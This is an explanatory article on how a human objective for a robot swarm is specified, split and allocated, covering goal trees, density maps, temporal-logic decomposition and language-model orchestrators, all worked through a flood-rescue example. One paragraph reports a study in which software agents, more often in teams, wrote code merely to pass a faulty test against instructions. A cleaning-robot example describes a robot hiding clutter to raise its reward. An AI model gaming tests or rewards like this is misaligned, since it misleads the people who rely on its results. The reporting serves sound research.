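# Who holds the goal when a robot swarm divides up a human objective

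## Robot swarms, human objectives and the steps between them

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots that work together without a central controller. Each robot senses its immediate surroundings, exchanges signals with nearby robots and acts only on that information. A swarm can cover a lot of ground and keep working when some of its robots break, which makes it useful in disasters and, more controversially, in war. Attwood (2026) reported in *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* that a drone swarm from the University of Bristol had won $500,000 in the XPRIZE Wildfire competition.

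A person who sends out a robot swarm has one objective for the whole group, but the robots have to be programmed individually, as *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) explains. A person or a program therefore has to translate the group's objective into instructions for each robot. The objective can change slightly in translation, and in some systems the robots never receive it.

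### Swarms and centrally planned teams

The idea of a robot swarm comes from ants, termites and other social insects, which build mounds and carry large prey with no insect in charge. The engineer Gerardo Beni coined "swarm intelligence" for a class of robotic systems, but biologists and optimisation researchers soon took the phrase over. "Swarm robotics" then came into use for work with physical machines. Between 2001 and 2005 the European SWARM-BOTS project built groups of up to 20 robots that could grip one another and move as one body. In 2014 a Harvard group demonstrated a swarm of 1,024 small robots called Kilobots.

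*Swarm Robotics* (Şahin, 2005) defines the field as the study of how to design many relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions. This became the standard definition. The paper adds five criteria: the robots should be autonomous, there should be many of them (Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20), they should fall into a few groups of identical machines, each should be poor at the task on its own, and each should sense and communicate only locally. A radio channel that reaches every robot is acceptable for loading a common program, but not for coordinating the robots afterwards.

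In a centrally planned multi-robot team, by contrast, one planner collects information from all the robots, decides what each will do and which route it will take, and sends out the instructions. Warehouses already run hundreds of robots this way. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. Central plans are efficient and engineers can check them against a formal specification, but they fail when the communication link fails. Swarms tolerate a broken link, but they are less efficient and rule out most of that checking.

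The term "swarm" is now used both for robots that organise themselves and for robots that are assigned roles. Some theorists keep to the strict sense, as in *Min-Sum Uniform Coverage Problem by Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), where the robots have no central controller, no identifying numbers and one shared algorithm. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), by contrast, robots sort garments, load a box onto a cart and position a wire harness, and each receives a written statement of the collective objective and a description of its own role. Şahin put most robot football teams outside swarm robotics because somebody assigns the roles before the match, and by that test *EgoSwarm* would probably fall outside too. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing drone swarm crucible* (2026), Pentagon officials want drone swarms with decentralised control and "minimal operator intervention" that still remain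 under "meaningful human command".

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, found that people disagree about whether a drone light show is a swarm. Engineers tend to say it is because the drones form the picture successfully, while biologists tend to say it isn't because the drones did not work the picture out among themselves. Vega and Nowzari drew up six conditions for a swarm and checked 13 published accounts of the term against them. Only four met all six. The last condition rules out leaders and outside control, and on their reading it also rules out robots that know the group's goal. That is stricter than most people's usage, but it draws the distinction that matters most here, since two groups of robots can both be called swarms when only one carries the goal on board.

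### An order for six robots

Suppose an operator tells two drones and four ground robots to "find everyone still in the flooded district and keep the hospital road clear." Six machines of two kinds would fit Şahin's criteria for a swarm poorly. But engineers could build this team with either a planner or local rules, and the order is short enough to follow from beginning to end.

The order leaves out a lot, including when the robots should stop searching. Nobody knows how many people are in the district, so no count of people found can show that the robots have found everyone, and somebody has to decide how much fruitless searching is enough. Somebody also has to decide whether the robots should search a block twice, since people move and a camera can miss a person behind a curtain. "Find" could mean reporting a person's position or staying until help arrives. "Clear" could mean free of debris,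 free of parked cars, or passable for an ambulance in 20 centimetres of water. The order also sets no priority between finding people and clearing the road, which matters if a ground robot on the hospital road hears someone shouting from a side street.

A human rescue crew would fill most of these gaps without noticing them, but robots have only what somebody has supplied. *Distill* (2026), a study of how people tell robots what they want, starts from the point that natural language is imprecise and ambiguous. It cites earlier work in which people tended to phrase commands indirectly.

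### From the order to what the team does

The first step is specification, which turns the objective into something a machine can use, such as a sentence, a logical formula, a marked map or a function to maximise. For the flood team, the specification might be a map divided into cells, each of which a robot must scan once with a heat camera, plus a rule that no object taller than a kerb may lie on the hospital road. This step already replaces the operator's goal of finding people with the goal of scanning cells.

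The next step is decomposition, which splits the specification into subtasks and sets the order in which the team must do them. The drones might survey the roofs before any ground robot enters a street, because their pictures show which streets are passable. Somebody also has to notice that a sighting creates a new subtask, which is to confirm it.

Allocation determines which robot does which subtask. Sharing a goal does not settle this, as Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* with an imaginary warehouse where all the robots aim to move every package to a loading zone. If each robot picks a package at random or takes whatever looks best to it, two may set off for the same small box, while packages that need two or three carriers stay where they are. Once each robot broadcasts which package it intends to fetch, the duplicated trips stop, but the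 heavy packages don't move until the robots also plan to lift together.

Each robot then needs a local objective or a local rule to act on. A local objective is a quantity the robot tries to maximise, such as the length of road free of debris on its own stretch. A local rule is a fixed response to what the robot senses, such as pushing any debris it meets to the nearest kerb. Only a local objective includes a measure of success, and it measures the robot's own success rather than the team's.

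The last step is interaction, which no single robot's program describes. Two ground robots on neighbouring stretches could push the same fallen branch back and forth across the boundary between them. Each push would improve one robot's own stretch, but the ambulance would still be waiting. The team's collective behaviour is what it does as a whole. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) calls such behaviour emergent when neither the individual robots' programs nor a central controller prescribes it, though researchers dispute exactly what should count as emergent.

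Not every system goes through all five steps. A strict swarm may skip decomposition and allocation. The designer then goes straight from the specification to a single rule that every robot follows, and any division of labour has to arise from how the robots interact. According to *CommandSwarm* (2026), swarms remain hard to operate because somebody must map a high-level intention onto coordinated low-level behaviours.

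### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

Misspecification is one of two kinds of fault that can separate the team from its objective. It is a difference, present from the start, between the objective and what somebody wrote down or assigned. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot. The owner wants everything put where it belongs, but the reward function counts visible clutter, so the robot could score well by hiding things under the tables. The risk grows when a program searches for the robots' behaviour automatically because, as *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) notes, an evolutionary search may raise the score in any way the function permits.

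In an experiment with a real swarm, *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), the goal was for 20 small wheeled robots to spread across an arena of about five square metres while staying off three black circles. Writing an objective function for such a mission normally takes an expert. The researchers instead gave a program five examples of good final positions to infer the function from. The program scored each robot's nearness to a circle as $10^{-2x/d}$, where $x$ is the distance to the circle and $d$ the diameter of the arena, so a robot at the circle scores 1 and a robot half the arena's diameter away scores 0.1. It then searched for weights on these scores that would account for the examples.

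The largest weights in the inferred function were positive and fell on the robot nearest to each circle, although the robots were supposed to stay off the circles and negative weights would be expected. The function therefore rewarded a robot for approaching a circle, and most of all for standing on it. Yet the resulting swarm did about as well as swarms designed with the original, correct function, apart from two outliers. This is probably because the three circles lay in different parts of the arena, so drawing a few robots towards each one also spread the swarm out. In an arena with a single circle, the same function might have gathered the robots there. A misspecified function can therefore go unnoticed as long as the environment compensates for the error.

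Drift is a difference between the objective and what the team pursues that appears or grows during the mission. Zhou and Hunt describe how it could arise when robots lose contact with a central planner. Each robot keeps the last instructions it received, which suit its circumstances at first but become outdated as the robots move and the situation changes. The robots' records of who is doing what begin to disagree, and the longer the separation lasts, the more work it takes to reconcile them. Zhou and Hunt infer this from the design of such systems and do not report a mission in which it happened, but the mechanism is easy to apply to a search mission. Suppose a ground robot with instructions to search block 12 loses radio contact behind a tall building. The planner then gives block 12 to a drone and reassigns the ground robot to the hospital road, but the ground robot doesn't receive the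 new instructions and never goes there.

A team can drift from its objective even if the robots don't change. If the hospital evacuates at noon and the operator no longer cares about the road, a team that keeps clearing it has drifted. A careful reader might, in principle, catch a misspecification before launch, but someone has to monitor the mission to notice drift.

### Where the goal can sit

A goal can sit in any of these places, and often in several at once:

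- the operator's mind, where it is most complete and where no machine can read it;
- the written specification;
- an orchestrator, a central program that turns the order into subtasks and revises them, for which DIU (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, offered up to $100 million in prizes and which, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports, the department has since advanced;
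- each robot, as a copy of the order or as a local objective;
- only the designer's mind, when the robots run fixed rules.

Who or what holds the goal varies between systems and affects what people can check. With a written specification, an engineer can ask the operator whether the text is right and separately check a plan against it. Engineers can also derive control laws that provably fulfil some tasks written in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. With an orchestrator, the operator can read a task list while the mission runs, but the list records what the program has ordered, and a robot behind a tall building may be doing something else.

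When every robot holds a copy of the goal in plain words, as in *EgoSwarm*, the copies are easy to read, but it is harder to predict what they will lead to. Teams of software agents, which people now also call swarms, illustrate the difficulty. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, under instructions that forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time, compared with 33% for teams in the first round. The experimenters traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Because the instructions forbade this throughout, reading them would not have been enough to predict how often agents cheated without running the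 agents and counting.

If the goal exists only in the designer's mind, the robots contain no statement of it to inspect. Gharbi and colleagues' robots come close to this. A search program used the inferred function in a simulator to choose among possible controllers, and the robots received only the chosen controller, a set of simple behaviours with conditions for switching between them. An inspector would find nothing in these robots about black circles to compare with the mission.

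Watching the robots does not show who holds the goal either. Vega and Nowzari imagine six robots moving round a circle, evenly spaced and at constant speed. Each robot may have a sensor that detects only whether another robot is in front of it, and turn one way when there is one and the other way when there isn't. Or each may have the position of a target, and steer to circle it and keep its distance from its neighbours. The paths can be identical, and only a disturbance would tell the two groups apart. If someone moves the target, the robots steering by its position should follow it, while the robots that only detect each other have no target to follow.

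The goal can also move during a mission. Zhou and Hunt propose teams that start under a central planner and switch to local coordination, region by region, when central control becomes too demanding or too dangerous. The planner releases a region once central control is more demanding than local coordination by a set margin, which keeps the team from switching back and forth. They have tested this only in simulation, and only for a planner whose computer is overloaded. The planner always decides when to release a region, but if the link has failed or the robots have reason to distrust the planner, they must judge when to rejoin from what they sense locally. For the flood operator, the goal would be in a readable task list before the handover and in six separate memories afterwards, some of them out of radio range. Zhou and Hunt list guaranteeing anything about the team while only some robots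 have switched as an open problem.

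## Writing an objective down and splitting it with logical guarantees

Guaranteeing anything about a team requires a specification that a program can process, and engineers write specifications in different notations. A tree of goals lists what the robots have to get done, a density map marks where they should spend their time, and a temporal-logic formula sets conditions on everything that happens from launch onwards. Each notation leaves out something the flood operator wants. Of the three, only temporal logic, with the automata that programs build from it, has a theory of when satisfying the separate parts satisfies the whole specification.

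### Trees of goals and tasks

A goal model is a tree with the mission at the top. The team must achieve every branch under an AND node but only one under an OR node. *Mission specification and decomposition for multi-robot systems* (Bernd Gil, Nunes Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) combines goal models with hierarchical task networks. This planning technique uses a library of methods to break each abstract task into smaller ones until only actions a robot can carry out remain. In the paper's example, robots prepare hospital rooms for new patients. The program looks up which rooms are unprepared and copies a branch of the tree for each one. One robot cleans the room, leaves and disinfects itself, and then two to four robots come in to move the furniture.

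The designer specifies the capabilities each action requires and how many robots each task takes, but never names a particular robot. The program produces valid sets of tasks, with constraints on their order and on which tasks the same robots must do. Other software allocates the tasks to robots.

This format suits the search half of the flood order, in which robots survey each block from the air and then search it on the ground. "Keep the hospital road clear" fits less well because it has no last step. A task network can require a condition to hold between one task and the next, but the road may need clearing again after the robots have finished every task on the list.

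A plan from such a tree also depends on the effects its author listed for each action. In the hospital example, the entry for moving furniture gives "prepared" as its effect on the room, so the planner treats the room as prepared once the furniture has moved, even if a nurse would disagree.

Bernd Gil and colleagues did check their trees with people. They modelled four hospital missions that others had described in ordinary language, and revised each model until the mission's author confirmed it. But the mission authors already knew the notation, and a ward manager might miss mistakes that they would catch.

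The method takes much more time and memory when tasks can be done in several ways. When robots could deliver each meal in three ways, the program took 0.6 seconds to plan five deliveries and about six and a half minutes to plan ten, and it ran out of memory at twenty. Three options for each delivery give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations for ten deliveries and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Bernd Gil and colleagues suggest planning in batches of five.

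Leaving particular robots out of the specification also helps once the mission is running. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) separates a mission objective, which is an outcome such as an analysed rock, from a task, which is the sequence of actions a particular robot takes to achieve it. Each objective is a point on a shared map, labelled with its type. To analyse a rock, a legged robot in the team can hold a spectrometer about 0.7 metres away, while a wheeled one can grind off the surface and take an X-ray measurement. If one robot breaks down, the objective stays on the map for another robot to meet in its own way. In a field test that imitated prospecting on the moon, five robots under one operator completed 82.3% of their assigned tasks even though one robot failed completely.

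An operator can read these objectives directly from the map. But the hospital road fits this format poorly too, because a point becomes inactive once a robot has completed it, while the road must stay clear along a whole stretch.

### Drawing where the swarm should spend its time

In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022), the operator draws the specification by shading a map on a tablet, marking some areas to explore and others to avoid. The robots then move so that the team's time in each place is proportional to its value on the map. The flood operator might mark the low-lying streets and a care home.

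The program describes the drawn map by its Fourier coefficients $\phi_k$, which break it into a sum of broad and narrow waves. The coefficients $c_k$ describe in the same way where the robots have been, averaged over time and over the team. Each robot steers to reduce the mismatch

$$\mathcal{E} = q\sum_k \Lambda_k\,(c_k - \phi_k)^2,$$

where $q$ is a constant and the weights $\Lambda_k$ are smaller for narrower waves, so the broad pattern counts for more than the details. Robots send one another their coefficients, and a robot that loses contact carries on with its own. Because $c_k$ is an average, the operator can use the same drawing for any number of robots. In simulation, swarms of 10, 25 and 50 rovers all came close to the drawn pattern after about 20 minutes.

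Meyer and colleagues tested the system at a field exercise in December 2019, part of a programme on swarm tactics called OFFSET, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They started with four rovers. When hardware trouble left only two, those two adjusted their paths and kept following the operator's drawings. In another run, the researchers entered the position of a valuable target by hand and the rovers converged on it. When the researchers relabelled the target as a device that disables robots, the rovers took about 40 seconds to move away. The rovers also kept covering the area during long network failures. Meyer and colleagues are not sure why, but they guess that the coverage pattern changes slowly enough for old information to stay useful. The exercise shows that the method works outdoors with a handful of rovers, but the evidence that it works with 50 comes from simulation.

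A density sets the share of search time each part of the area gets, but not the total amount of searching. When 10, 25 and 50 simulated rovers followed the same drawing, the larger swarms detected more of the markers hidden in the area. A small team can therefore match the drawing almost perfectly and still miss people. From a mismatch near zero, the flood operator would know that the robots were searching in the right proportions, but not whether they had searched enough.

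A density also cannot express order or conditions, so the operator cannot draw "survey the street before anyone enters it" or "confirm every sighting". Areas to avoid are only areas of low value. A robot that cuts quickly across one adds little to the mismatch, so a real ban needs some other mechanism. The program also keeps only ten coefficients in each direction, which blurs anything much narrower than a tenth of the map, probably including the hospital road.

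### "Eventually" and "always"

Temporal logic can express order and conditions. A formula in linear temporal logic, the most common kind in robotics, is true or false of a whole run, meaning the sequence of situations from launch onwards. It starts from basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a robot has scanned block 12". Two operators then extend these statements over time:

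- $\Diamond p$, "eventually $p$", holds if $p$ is true now or at some later moment.
- $\Box p$, "always $p$", holds if $p$ is true now and at every later moment.

With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\rightarrow$ for "if … then", the flood order might become

$$\bigwedge_b \Diamond\,\mathit{scanned}_b \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_b \Box(\mathit{sighting}_b \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{confirmed}_b) \;\wedge\; \Box(\mathit{blocked} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{clear}).$$

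In words, the robots eventually scan every block $b$, they eventually confirm every sighting, and whenever something blocks the road, the road is eventually clear again.

For the last part, the most direct translation of "keep the road clear", $\Box\,\mathit{clear}$, fails if a branch already lies across the road at launch, because the formula is then false from the first moment and the robots cannot make it true. $\Diamond\Box\,\mathit{clear}$ requires the road to become clear at some point and stay clear, which no team can guarantee while trees are still falling. The version above is achievable but lax, since a team can leave the road blocked for six hours before clearing it and still satisfy the formula. Adding a deadline would require a timer or a richer logic. If the mission has a fixed end time, such as noon, $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{clear}$, which looks like "clear again and again",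 only requires the road to be clear at the last moment.

The first part of the formula still counts scanned blocks rather than people, because a sensor or a record must be able to show whether a basic statement is true, and neither can show whether everyone has been found.

In a process called synthesis, a program can sometimes turn a formula into a controller that is certain to satisfy it. *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, by Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit, does this for swarms that react to events. In its example, the robots form triangles in three rooms, but if they detect danger they form a square and a hexagon around targets in two other rooms. The program turns the formula into a single automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. Each robot carries a copy and coordinates with its neighbours to decide which robots go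 where.

In this system, a statement that names only a region means that at least one robot is there. The formula therefore doesn't specify how many robots go to each place, so a separate calculation sets minimum and maximum numbers before the robots start. This calculation accounts for later splits, so a group that will split into three has at least three robots.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation and with ten small robots in a laboratory. The guarantee assumes a known map, unbroken communication links across the swarm and robots that can all detect the relevant events. It also assumes that the swarm reacts only between steps. If a wall collapsed while the flood robots were moving to new positions, they would not change their plan until all of them had arrived.

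### When local success adds up to team success

Each robot could carry only its own part of the plan instead of the whole plan. *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009) works out exactly when this is safe for two robots. *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) extends the result to any number of robots.

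They write the team's task as an automaton $A_S$ in which each event leads from a given state to at most one next state. Robot $i$ can observe or perform only the events in its own set $E_i$. To get its local task $P_i(A_S)$, they erase all other events from the team's task and merge the states that those events connected. They then recombine the local tasks under the rule that robots perform shared events together and private events whenever their own task permits. The team's task is decomposable if the result is equivalent to the original:

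$$P_1(A_S) \parallel P_2(A_S) \parallel \cdots \parallel P_n(A_S) \;\cong\; A_S.$$

The symbol $\cong$ stands for bisimulation, which means that each side can match every move of the other and is still able to do so afterwards. Karimadini and Lin proved that this holds exactly when the task meets four conditions:

1. **Choice.** If two events are both possible, either some robot observes both or the task permits both, in either order.
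2. **Order.** If two events follow one another and no robot observes both, swapping them makes no difference to what may happen next.
3. **Mixing.** Robots that meet at a shared event cannot join pieces of different permitted runs into a forbidden one.
4. **Ambiguity.** If the same event can take a robot's local task to two different states, the same continuations are possible from both.

The order condition fails if a drone must survey a street before a ground robot enters, but the ground robot cannot detect the survey. The ground robot's local task is then only "enter", so it may go in first. Adding a shared event fixes this. The drone broadcasts "survey finished", and the ground robot waits for that message before entering.

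Mixing plans is easier to overlook. Suppose the flood team has two plans for getting an ambulance past a fallen tree. In plan A, a ground robot pushes the tree into a side street and announces "route ready", and the ambulance drives straight on. In plan B, the robot leaves the tree alone and announces "route ready", and a drone guides the ambulance through the side street. The drone hears the same announcement in both plans, so it may follow plan B after the ground robot has followed plan A, and guide the ambulance into the tree. If the ground robot follows plan B and the drone follows plan A, the drone may wait when it should be guiding, which breaks the ambiguity condition. Karimadini and Lin's repair for such cases would let the drone also observe the push.

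The proof compares the team's task with the recombined local tasks in both directions. Erasing events never removes a permitted run, so the recombined tasks can always match the team's task. The first three conditions ensure that they allow nothing extra, and the fourth ensures that the two directions of matching agree. A second theorem shows that if each robot, under its own controller, is equivalent to its local task, then the whole team is equivalent to the original task. This holds because replacing each component with an equivalent one leaves the combination equivalent.

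A weaker theorem needs only the first three conditions, but it guarantees only that the team does nothing the task forbids, which would be true even if the robots never left the depot.

Karimadini and Lin worked through a case in which three robots respond to a fire. The firefighting robot enters the burning room by a one-way door and has to leave by a heavy one, which the other two must push open together. The decomposition works because the robots share a few events. The firefighter learns when the heavy door is open, and the other two learn when the firefighter is out and they can let the door close. This is useful to an engineer because it identifies which messages the robots have to send by radio.

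Checking decomposability takes much more computation as teams grow. In the worst case, the direct method takes a number of steps proportional to $|Q|^{2n}$ for $n$ robots and $|Q|$ states, which is $10^{12}$ for six robots and ten states. Checking Karimadini and Lin's conditions usually takes fewer steps, but the number of robots is still in the exponent.

The theorem also assumes that every robot sharing an event learns when it happens, so moving robots have to stay in radio range. The guarantee would not cover the ground robot behind the tall building. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) studies which tasks still decompose when some events fail. *Communicate only when necessary* (2011) examines how to change the local tasks to make an undecomposable task decomposable.

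A program can also search for a good split. In *Decomposition of Finite LTL Specifications for Efficient Multi-Agent Planning*, Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas start with one temporal-logic mission that has a definite end and try to divide it into parts that robots can carry out independently. They translate the mission's formula into an automaton that tracks progress, then look for states where a run can be cut into two parts that can be done in either order. For example, a run that scans block 1 and then block 2 can be cut between the blocks, but a run that must survey a street before entering it cannot be cut between those steps.

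*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Temporal Logic Goals*, by the same researchers, combines this with allocation. The planner links the robots' individual models end to end at the states where a cut is safe, and a single search finds where to cut and which robot takes each piece. This avoids modelling every combination of robot positions. Six robots with 100 possible positions each have $10^{12}$ joint positions, but only 600 individual ones. The saving depends on the pieces being independent, so two robots pushing a heavy door together would need a different method.

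Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) arranges the mission in layers of formulas instead of one long formula. Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues plan for robots that may fail, reassigning tasks to maximise the expected number that the team completes. Allowing for failure is more realistic for a flood, but an expected number is not a guarantee, and a simple count gives an empty warehouse the same weight as a block of flats. *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026) presents a planner for partly known environments that minimises the largest possible regret, which is the gap between how a plan turns out and how the best plan would have done with full knowledge.

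### One robot at a time on the hospital road

Suppose the flood operator also limits the hospital road to one ground robot at a time, so that an ambulance can get past. If $r_i$ means "robot $i$ is on the road", this limit is $\Box\neg(r_i \wedge r_j)$ for every pair of ground robots, where $\neg$ means "not". Robots acting separately cannot check this formula, because each can detect only whether it is on the road itself.

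The choice condition fails here. When the road is empty, either robot may enter, but once one has entered, the other may not. With the other robot's movements erased, each local task permits entry, so both robots can enter. Karimadini and Lin's simplest example of a failed choice is also a task that permits either of two events but not both.

Cleverer local rules don't help much. If the rules separately allow robot 1 and robot 2 to be on the road at 10:15, and the robots can neither communicate nor see each other, both could be there at once. Rules that guarantee the limit must therefore give permission to at most one robot at each moment, which amounts to a timetable fixed in advance.

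The strictest timetable is "never enter the road", or $\Box\neg r_i$ for every robot. A one-line proof shows that it guarantees the new limit. But then no ground robot can drive onto the hospital road to clear it, or search a block whose only access is that road, so the team fails at both halves of the original order.

Reserving the road for one robot is less drastic, but that robot then has to search every block along it, and no other robot can take over if it breaks down. The robots could also announce when they enter and leave, which turns private events into shared ones and restores the choice condition, but only while the radio works. A robot that hears nothing cannot tell whether the road is empty or the link is broken, so the safe response is to stay off. Where reception is poor, the robots are therefore following the "never enter" rule again.

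### What a proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers only the objective as written. A proof that the robots will scan every block holds even if the cameras miss people. Model checking has the same limit, since it searches a system's possible states for violations of a written formula. Defenders of formal methods reply that people expose the gaps in an objective by writing it down precisely.

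The flood order partly supports the reply. To write "keep the road clear" in temporal logic, someone has to decide what should happen when the road is blocked. Writing the order formally also exposes contradictions. If a synthesis program is given "search every block on the ground" and "never enter the hospital road", and one block on the map can be reached only by that road, it will find no plan, and the operator will learn of the conflict before launch. But no tool will detect that the formula should have mentioned people behind curtains, because the formula is consistent without them.

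Written orders between people have the same weakness. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a field experiment by Shattuck in which army battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of their intent. Their company commanders then had to respond to unforeseen situations. The battalion commanders judged only 17 of 32 responses to match their intent, and on closer inspection six of those were poor matches. Some pairs disagreed about what words such as "delay" meant. How long a pair had worked together made no significant difference.

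Formal notation would probably have settled the meaning of "delay", but not what a commander wanted in a situation nobody had thought of. Shattuck's procedure suggests looking for such gaps in a formula by showing the operator some runs that satisfy it, including awkward ones such as the road blocked for six hours, and asking whether they are acceptable. The operator wouldn't have to read the notation. The difficulty of reading it has also led researchers to pair temporal logic with language models.

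Holder also cites an experiment by Winner and colleagues in which people interpreted an intent more consistently, and adapted better, when it gave explicit priorities instead of preferred courses of action. Ordinary temporal logic can't express priorities, because every condition joined by "and" is equally compulsory. The flood team's formula therefore still lacks a priority between people and road, as the original order did.

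## Language models that turn an order into subtasks

An operator who cannot read temporal logic can still type the flood order as a plain sentence. Many robotics researchers now give such sentences to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and have it write the list of subtasks. The model contains general knowledge that a goal tree or a formula lacks, such as the fact that people in a flood climb onto roofs. But it can also name a street that doesn't exist, or write a plausible subtask that does nothing for the mission. Engineers therefore build an orchestrator, a system that combines the model with ordinary programs that check its output and take over the work it does badly.

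### From a sentence to a task graph

Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, describe an orchestrator for disasters that keep changing while the robots work. Each call to the language model uses a two-part prompt. The fixed part contains the mission in ordinary language, the rules and competing priorities, each robot's abilities, the actions the model may use and the format of the answer. If the flood operator wants people to take priority over the road, that instruction goes here. A program rebuilds the other part at every call from a shared map of regions and the connections between them. This part lists what the robots last saw in each region and when, where each robot is, what it is doing and which subtasks have failed.

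Ground robots in this system have four actions: go to a region, inspect it at close range, escort people to a safe zone, and search around the place where another robot last saw them. The model can build subtasks only from the actions on its list, so the flood team would need at least one more, for pushing debris.

The model writes out its reasoning and then returns the subtasks with a dependency graph, which records which subtasks have to wait for others. For the flood team it might return:

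1. Inspect block 12.
2. Push the fallen branch off the hospital road.
3. Escort the two people in block 9 to the school, after the branch is off the road.

The escort has to wait because the way to the school runs along the hospital road.

The model can also assign some robots to a routine that runs by itself. Mendoza and colleagues supplied a coverage routine that has drones spend time in each region in proportion to its importance, much as Meyer and colleagues' rovers followed an operator's shading. The model picks which drones take part but does not choose where they fly.

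Next, a checker tests the answer. Every action must be on the list and have the right inputs, and every region must be on the map. A subtask may not depend on one that the checker has rejected or that the model never defined, and dependencies may not be circular. If the answer fails a test, the checker returns it with the reason, and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

A separate optimisation program, not the language model, assigns subtasks to the ground robots. It minimises the total time the robots need to reach and finish their subtasks. It repeats the calculation at every call and can move a subtask to a robot that has become quicker. A small penalty on switching keeps robots from swapping subtasks to save only a few seconds.

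### What the checker lets through

None of the checker's tests compares a subtask with the mission. If the model generates a subtask to inspect block 99 in a district of 40 blocks, the checker rejects it because block 99 is not on the map. But if the model generates a subtask to push debris off Mill Lane, a street behind the hospital that no ambulance uses, the checker accepts it. Mill Lane is the wrong street to clear, but the action is on the list, the lane is on the map and the subtask doesn't depend on another. The optimisation program then picks the robot that can clear the lane soonest.

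The model could also choose the wrong action even when it picks the correct location. Its instructions describe "go to" as positioning only and recommend "inspect" for finding out what is in a region. If the model instead told a robot to "go to" block 12, the subtask would count as complete when the robot arrived, even if it had not looked closely at the block.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the checker examines only the subtasks it receives. If the list leaves out the hospital road, the checker has nothing to reject. A temporal-logic formula would make the omission detectable, because a run in which the road stays blocked violates the formula. With a language model and this kind of checker, the mission text in the prompt is the only full statement of the objective, and no program tests the subtasks against it.

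The checker also depends on the map, which can be wrong. In the simulation that Mendoza and colleagues used, drones sometimes miss people on the ground. The map then marks the region as clear and the coverage routine gives that region less importance, so the drones return less often and are less likely to find the people they missed. For the same reason, the flood team becomes less likely to find the person behind the curtain.

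### An area searched once

A search mission of this kind has no natural end, and language models handle that badly. Mendoza and colleagues tested the approach of CoMuRoS, an earlier orchestrator that calls its language model again only when a relevant event occurs, and it rescued 32.5% of the civilians. Because the drones were the fastest robots, the model kept assigning them to escort people, which left no robot searching for others. Few relevant events then occurred, so the orchestrator rarely called the model again.

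The model's generated reasoning repeatedly included the claim that no more exploration was necessary because the robots had observed every region once. Rewriting the mission to stress that a fire was spreading and people were leaving their houses did not help much.

The flood order didn't specify how much searching was enough when no one had been found, and the model chose one pass on its own. Although one pass might be reasonable when looking for a lost suitcase, it can miss people in a flood, because someone can wade into a block ten minutes after the drone has left.

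The main remedy is to add the age of the observations to the prompt, including the average across the map and the regions that have gone longest without being observed. In one pair of runs, the prompt with ages showed that the oldest observation was 202 steps old, or more than five and a half hours of simulated time. The model assigned all three drones to coverage, and they found the last group of people. Without the ages, the prompt showed only that no region remained unobserved. The model released the drones for other work, and the team never found that group. This is only one example, but it fits what happened with CoMuRoS.

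The orchestrator also calls the model when a subtask fails, when all the robots have finished their subtasks, or when the map changes in a way that matters. A person has to declare in advance which changes matter. If the flood operator lists new people but forgets fallen trees, a tree across the hospital road will not trigger a new plan, and the branch-clearing subtask may have to wait until another event triggers a call to the model.

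Two more remedies deal with overload. Earlier systems sent the model the whole mission history at every call, so the prompt grew throughout the mission and filled up with outdated facts. Mendoza and colleagues send only the current summary. Handing drones to the coverage routine also reduces the number of robots the model has to handle.

People who move are still difficult to track. If a distant drone reports a person and a ground robot then finds someone in a pink shirt nearby, the map may count one person or two. In one run, robots had reported people in two regions, and a robot was on its way to escort one group. Seven steps later, both regions were empty and two people had appeared in an adjacent one. A fixed task list would have sent the robot to an empty region, but the model cancelled the escort, ordered a search around each empty region and sent an escort to the new sighting.

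### What the remedies achieved

The simulated city was a 10-by-10 grid of regions, each 250 metres across. Over about 14 hours of simulated time, fire spread from two places while roughly 14 groups of one to four people appeared, moved around and needed an escort to safety. Mendoza and colleagues had built their orchestrator on SPINE-HT, which was also its strongest competitor. Results are averages over five runs, and each step represents 100 seconds. Providers measure a model's input and output in tokens, which are word fragments.

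| Set-up | Civilians rescued | Steps to rescue | Calls to the model | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.1% | 102.3 | 32.4 | 0.41 |
| No coverage routine | 93.1% | 82.1 | 62.0 | 0.89 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 83.1% | 105.2 | 25.8 | 1.16 |
| SPINE-HT | 89% | 106.9 | 33.6 | 2.40 |
| CoMuRoS | 32.5% | 90.1 | 14.2 | 0.45 |

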